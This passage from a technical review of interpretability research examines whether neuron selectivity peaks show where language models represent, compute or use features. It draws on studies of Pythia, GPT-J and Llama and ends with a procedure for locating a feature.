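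A better test is the prediction that the matched neurons, but not the others, become more selective as models grow. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of the matched neurons' effects on output tokens rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons stayed near zero. These averages combine all layers, so we can learn little from them about where in the network selectivity increased.

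Also as expected, matched neurons in larger Pythia models had more of their strongest activations on code and mathematics and fewer on general prose, relative to how common each is in the text. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. The change fits the idea that a larger network can give individual neurons to features further down the ranking.

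Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons from the same layer of Pythia 6.9B, about halfway through the network. Both fired most strongly on JavaScript, but only one had a match in OPT. They used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The matched neuron reached an F1 of 0.98 and the other only 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. This is only one pair of neurons, but it shows that selectivity can vary widely within a layer.

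In an appendix, the researchers divided each Pythia model into twelve bands of relative depth and measured the share of matched neurons in each. The neurons were unevenly distributed, but there was no consistent pattern across model sizes. In Pythia 6.9B, they were concentrated in the early layers. Vision models had no consistent pattern either.

This is evidence against a universal peak in the middle layers, though only for neurons that two models share. A dedicated neuron has no match in a model that represents the same feature differently. A match also doesn't prove that a neuron is dedicated, because the matching neurons could both respond to the same mixture of features.

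### Training and architecture

Feature statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because networks can learn different codes for the same features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 artificial features into 64 dimensions and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at once. They tested each feature separately and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature produced more than 99.9% of the neuron's summed response to all features.

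Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which kept them from firing on interference from other features, while the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues could reliably produce highly monosemantic networks by starting training with negative biases. This is another reason to doubt that the negative biases in Pythia's early layers are a sign of shared codes.

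These networks had twice as many neurons as features, enough for every feature to have its own neuron. The networks became more monosemantic as neurons were added, as expected from the capacity argument. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, and if so, no training method could give each feature its own neuron.

Dedicated neurons can also help with computation. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data in 25 clusters. In each cluster, a different direction in the input determined the correct output. The networks did not receive the cluster labels, so they had to learn which direction mattered for each input. This resembles using a Go neuron to predict what follows "return" in Go code.

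They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster. A specialised neuron could still fire on other clusters, so they also measured whether more than half of its squared activation came from its own cluster. The last column is the product of the two percentages, which estimates the share of neurons that passed both tests.

| Activation function | Neurons in use | Specialised | Of those, fire mostly on their own cluster | Pass both tests |
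|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% (about 400) |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% (about 150) |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% (about 170) |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% (about 100) |

ReLU had the smallest share of neurons that passed both tests but the largest number of them. Pythia uses GELU, while Llama, Gemma and Qwen use gated functions related to ReGLU and SwiGLU. The activation function could therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies of different model families, but a one-layer network is not enough to infer its effect on a language model.

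The clusters are mutually exclusive, as phrases are, yet many neurons specialised. The network had thousands of neurons for 25 clusters, so the clusters didn't have to share neurons. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, such networks can learn from far fewer examples than methods that use one small set of relevant directions for all the data. So a network may develop dedicated neurons because different inputs need different rules, even when interference is not a problem.

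The training objective may matter too. Dravid and colleagues observed steady growth in matched neurons, except in DINOv3, a vision model. DINOv3's training pushes intermediate representations to keep statistics they had earlier in training. The researchers suspect this changes how features are arranged among neurons, but did not test it.

### Evidence from toy networks and language models

| Explanation | Toy networks or theory | Language models |
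|---|---|---|
| Rare features share, while important ones get their own neuron | Supported by experiments that varied frequency and importance | Consistent with the phrase and context neurons in Pythia, but no comparable experiment |
| Features that exclude one another share cheaply | Supported by geometric constructions | Consistent with the phrase detectors, but no comparison with equally rare features that can coincide |
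| Larger networks isolate more features, more cleanly | Predicted by the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues | Supported for neurons shared between models, with proxies for selectivity |
| Training settings affect whether codes are dedicated | Shown by Jermyn and colleagues | Not tested with the same methods |
| Neurons specialise because different inputs need different rules | Shown by Abedsoltan and colleagues | Not tested |

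At least one experiment has directly tested the effect of architecture in language models. Changing the nonlinearity to SoLU made more neurons easy to interpret. The models still had to predict ordinary text, so the increase came from the change to the network rather than from a change in the features it had to learn.

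## What a selectivity peak says about where a feature is located

Suppose that a researcher has measured neuron selectivity for French text in every layer of a model and found a clear peak in layer 13. According to proposition (c), this layer is where the feature is located. But researchers use "located" in at least three senses:

- where one can read the feature from the activations
- where the model computes it
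- where changing it changes the model's behaviour

Researchers can use a selectivity peak to answer only the first question, and only for single neurons. They measure selectivity by running text through the model and recording its activations, without changing anything. To answer the other two questions, they need to intervene, for example by erasing a signal or ablating a neuron.

### A feature that stays in the residual stream

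An invented example shows how far apart the three answers can be. Forty neurons in layer 6 are each slightly more active on French text. Together they add a signal of size 1 along a direction *u* in the residual stream, and no later layer removes it. Reading that direction after layer ℓ gives

$$u \cdot h_\ell = x + \varepsilon_\ell$$

where *x* is 1 for French text and 0 for other text, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the interference from everything else in the stream. The interference has a standard deviation of 1 at first. Layer 12 clears away some features that the model no longer needs, which halves the interference, and later layers then write new features that bring it back to 1. Only layer 9 uses the signal to influence the prediction.

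| After layer | Signal | Interference | Texts identified correctly | Effect of erasing the signal here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 50% | None |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 69% | Changes the prediction |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 69% | Changes the prediction |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 84% | None |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 69% | None |

The signal is equally strong from layer 6 onwards but easiest to read after layer 12. By then it no longer matters, because layer 9 has already used it.

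A neuron in layer 13 whose input direction is *u* would be the best single indicator of French in this model. None of the forty neurons that compute the feature would look selective, and ablating the neuron in layer 13 would do nothing unless a later layer used its output. The selectivity peak would therefore be seven layers after the model computes the feature and four layers after the model uses it.

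A feature can be computed across several layers. For example, layer 6 might combine evidence that earlier layers gathered from accents, common words and word endings, in which case each of those layers did part of the computation.

### Training networks to be less selective

The usual way to test whether selective neurons matter is to ablate them, as Gurnee and colleagues did with context neurons in Pythia. But ablation can miss a neuron's importance when other neurons carry the same information. It also cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons, because the rest of a trained network has adapted to them.

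Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing how selective the neurons became during training. They worked with image classifiers, so their results are now mainly of historical interest for language models, but few studies have manipulated selectivity so directly. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{\text{SI}}$$

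The first part is the ordinary classification loss, where $y_c$ is the correct label and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class *c*. The second part contains $\mu_{\text{SI}}$, the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Training penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In the 18-layer network ResNet18, reducing the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on a set of small images from 51.6% to 53.6%, and accuracy was no worse than normal at an index of 0.12. In a second network, cutting the index by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested, and at the largest, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

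A network could satisfy the penalty by making combinations of units selective instead of single units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just moved their selectivity into combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same whatever the penalty, perhaps because those layers are so close to the output.

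Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later found, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, that the importance of selective units depends on depth and on the stage of training. They studied ResNet-50, a larger network whose layers form four successive modules, and ablated more and more units in one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or choosing at random. Random ablation did more damage in the first three modules at every stage of training, but ablating the selective units did more damage in the last module.

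Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first pass through the training data. It then fell within a few passes in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Penalizing selectivity in the earlier modules impaired learning if the penalty applied from the start, but made no substantial difference if it began after five passes. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in these modules are mostly left over from an early phase in which they were useful. The short-lived German neurons in Pythia 70M may be similar.

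The two studies disagree about whether a penalty from the start of training is harmful, possibly because they used different networks and images. Neither result applies directly to language models, because an image classifier's classes are also its outputs. A class-selective unit near the end of the classifier is therefore more like a neuron that promotes one token than one that responds to French text. But if selective units matter less than random ones in three modules and more in the fourth, a selectivity score alone cannot identify the layer where a network depends on a feature.

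### Finding a fact and editing it

Even a method that intervenes on a model can point to the wrong place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of intervention on facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. One was causal tracing, which other researchers had used to decide where a model stores a fact.

Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again but restores the original activations at one token in a few adjacent layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

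$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring five MLP layers brought the probability back to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5. A large effect means those layers carry information about the fact.

The second intervention was an edit with ROME, which changes the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer.

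The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. It should be positive if facts are best edited where tracing finds them. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, to see whether tracing was more closely related to those edits. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in an artificial task where the edit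 had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly what causal tracing does.

Averaging over many facts had hidden the mismatch, because tracing and editing both favour early-to-middle layers on average. The choice of layer 6 for ROME was based on averaged tracing results. For individual facts, tracing often pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but an edit at layer 6 still worked.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but not where to intervene. Their experiments used short English prompts and a model that is small by current standards, and rewriting a weight matrix is a more forceful intervention than ablating a few neurons. Still, there is even less reason to expect a selectivity peak to identify the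 best layer for an edit, because selectivity, unlike causal tracing, doesn't measure an effect on the output.

### A few hundred neurons for verb agreement

Another approach starts from a behaviour and looks across all layers for the neurons responsible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". When the two nouns differ in number, the model has to ignore the closer one.

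The researchers used four sentence templates. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons and another 40 pairs to test them. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The measure *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

A circuit *C* is a small set of components that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To test it, Arora and colleagues fixed all the other components of the same kind at their average values. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the others alone. This gives two scores:

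$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*M*) is the result for the intact model and *m*(∅) the result with all the components fixed. *m*(*C*) is the result when only the circuit can vary, and $m(\bar C)$ when everything except the circuit can vary. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

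The second score, completeness, tests whether another group of neurons could do the same job as the circuit. If one could, the model would still produce the right verb without the circuit, and completeness would be well above 0.

The researchers chose each circuit by giving every component an attribution score and keeping the highest-scoring ones. They first computed the scores with integrated gradients, starting from the component's value in the paired sentence instead of from zero. With this method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates.

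A single matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, maps the neurons' activations to the block's output, so the difference comes from the choice of axes. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because they form a privileged basis. Circuit size depends on the axes, unlike the whole-layer measures discussed earlier, so it can be used as evidence about individual neurons.

With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. A second attribution method, RelP, closed this gap. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for the current input, and scores a neuron *v* by

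$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where *x* and *x′* are the two sentences in a pair. The constants are used only to calculate the scores, and the tests run on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The SAEs needed no fewer features, although researchers had trained them specifically to find sparse ones. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were again far better than MLP outputs and came close to the SAEs.

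Llama 3.1 8B has almost 460,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction. But the researchers count a neuron separately at each token, so one that matters at three tokens counts three times. The 200 are the neurons whose variation determines which verb form the model prefers. The circuit can omit essential neurons that do the same thing in every sentence, such as those that make the model expect a verb at all, because the researchers fix neurons outside the circuit at their averages over the test sentences, not at zero.

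### Where the agreement neurons are

The most influential MLP neurons were spread fairly evenly over the model's depth. When the researchers used MLP outputs instead, the top components were heavily concentrated in the last two layers. Looking only at the outputs would have shown a sharp late peak for the same behaviour in the same model.

Arora and colleagues also listed the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The table gives the layers of the highest-scoring neurons, with layers numbered from 1.

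| Word | Layers, out of 32 | What the neurons mostly represent |
|---|---|---|
| secretaries | 13 to 26 | Whether the subject is plural |
| near | 16 to 20 | Whether the subject is plural |
| cars | 30 to 32 for the top five | Whether the verb should be plural |

A neuron in layer 18 fires on plural nouns in several languages, but the top five neurons at "cars" are in the last three layers, where the model is about to produce the verb. So the neurons selective for "plural" are in one range of layers when it is a property of the subject and in another when it is a property of the next word. A profile that combined all the words would mix the two ranges.

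Some of the important neurons are not very selective. One in layer 20 has strongly negative values on plural subjects in English, but positive values on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". A search for dedicated plural neurons might rank it low, even though it has the highest score of any neuron at "secretaries".

Facts give a similar picture. The researchers asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

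| Group | Layers of its neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 1, 6 |
| Texas | 7, 22 |
| The concept of a state | 1, 3, 5, 20, 22, 22 |
| The concept of a capital | 4, 5, 14, 17, 20, 21 |
| Output a capital | 18, 22, 24, 24 |
| Output "Austin" | 31, 32, 32 |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "the concept of a state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 24, from the group that outputs a capital, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

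The order of the groups makes sense, from Dallas in the early layers to "Austin" at the end. But the two Texas neurons are 15 layers apart, and neither layer is the sole location of Texas. Because the researchers chose these 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions, the table can't show how common nameable neurons are at each depth. It does show that a behaviour can depend on a few neurons that aren't concentrated in one layer.

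### Choosing a layer by its selectivity

Researchers often have to pick one layer for an intervention, and a selectivity peak is a convenient way to choose it. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used such a peak to improve seven models' estimates of how likely their answers are to be right. They worked with directions in the residual stream, not neurons, and their "selectivity" is a property of an intervention.

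They collected pairs of sentences, one ambiguous ("John and Anna are married") and one clear ("John and Anna are married to each other"). In each layer, the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gave a candidate direction for ambiguity. They then asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous while moving the stream forwards or backwards along this direction. The steering effect Δ is the resulting change in the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Selectivity in layer ℓ is

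$$\mathrm{Sel}(\ell) = \overline{\Delta}_{\text{ambiguous}}(\ell) - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{clear}}(\ell)$$

where the bars stand for averages over sentences. They averaged the result over eleven steering strengths and several kinds of ambiguity, and chose the layer with the highest value.

In all seven models, the peak was in the early-to-middle layers. Nikas and colleagues infer from this that models represent ambiguity most cleanly relatively early. But the score also depends on what later layers do with the change. A change in an early layer passes through more layers, any of which could respond differently to ambiguous and clear sentences. The peak could therefore be early even if ambiguity were easier to read from later layers.

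Because the score is a difference, it also tends to be higher in layers where steering has a large effect on all sentences. Steering that moves the answer by 6 for ambiguous sentences and 5 for clear ones scores 1. Steering that moves it by 1 and 0.2 scores 0.8, although its effect is five times as large on the ambiguous sentences as on the clear ones. The position of the peak also varied with the token at which the researchers measured the activations.

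They compared all layers on this score but ran the main experiments only at the layer they chose. Their fine-tuning method, DART, discourages the model from changing its activations at that layer except along the ambiguity directions. On a set of open questions, DART reduced Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) from 0.543 to 0.090, compared with 0.127 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.136 for DART with random directions.

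The ambiguity directions therefore seem to help, though most of the improvement came with fine-tuning of any kind. The random directions controlled for the choice of direction but not the choice of layer. Testing whether the selectivity peak was a good guide to which layer to fine-tune would require repeating the fine-tuning at several other layers and checking whether those with higher selectivity gave better results.

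### A procedure for locating a feature

These studies suggest an order of work for someone who wants to locate a feature such as "this text is French".

1. Sweep all the layers. Record the activations of the MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity, in every layer and score them with the same index. Plot the best neuron and the number of neurons above a threshold separately.

2. Plot accuracy against *k* in each layer. Train *k*-sparse probes from one neuron upwards, and a probe on all the neurons, to tell a distributed code from missing information.

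3. Compare the scores with baselines: random directions in the same layer, the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and an untrained copy of the model.

4. Read the activations on broad text. Sample from the neuron's whole range of activations, not just the strongest. A good probe score is not enough: in the bigram test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, the chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 even though they were not dedicated to the phrases.

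5. Ablate the neurons, first one at a time and then in groups. Fix them at their average values and measure the damage on text with and without the feature. Then ablate the same number of random neurons in the same layer for comparison. If the feature serves a specific behaviour, measure faithfulness and completeness as well.

6. Look for the source. Remove the output of each earlier block in turn and check whether the selective neuron still responds. If it goes quiet when layer 6 is missing, it is probably passing on something that layer 6 helped to compute.

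The first four steps show where one can read the feature, and the fifth tests where the model uses it. Even a convincing description of a neuron cannot establish that use, as the tests of GPT-4's explanations showed. For features without dedicated neurons, one can instead erase directions in the residual stream, as in causal basis extraction.

Removing a block can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the feature, so the sixth step is the least certain. A more careful version replaces the block's output with its output on a similar text in another language. If the neuron then responds as it would to that language, the block was supplying the evidence for French.

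For the invented French feature, the best single neuron in the sweep would be in layer 13. The probes would show a distributed code in layer 6, and removing layer 6's output would stop the neuron from activating. Erasing the signal would affect the prediction only if it were done before layer 9.
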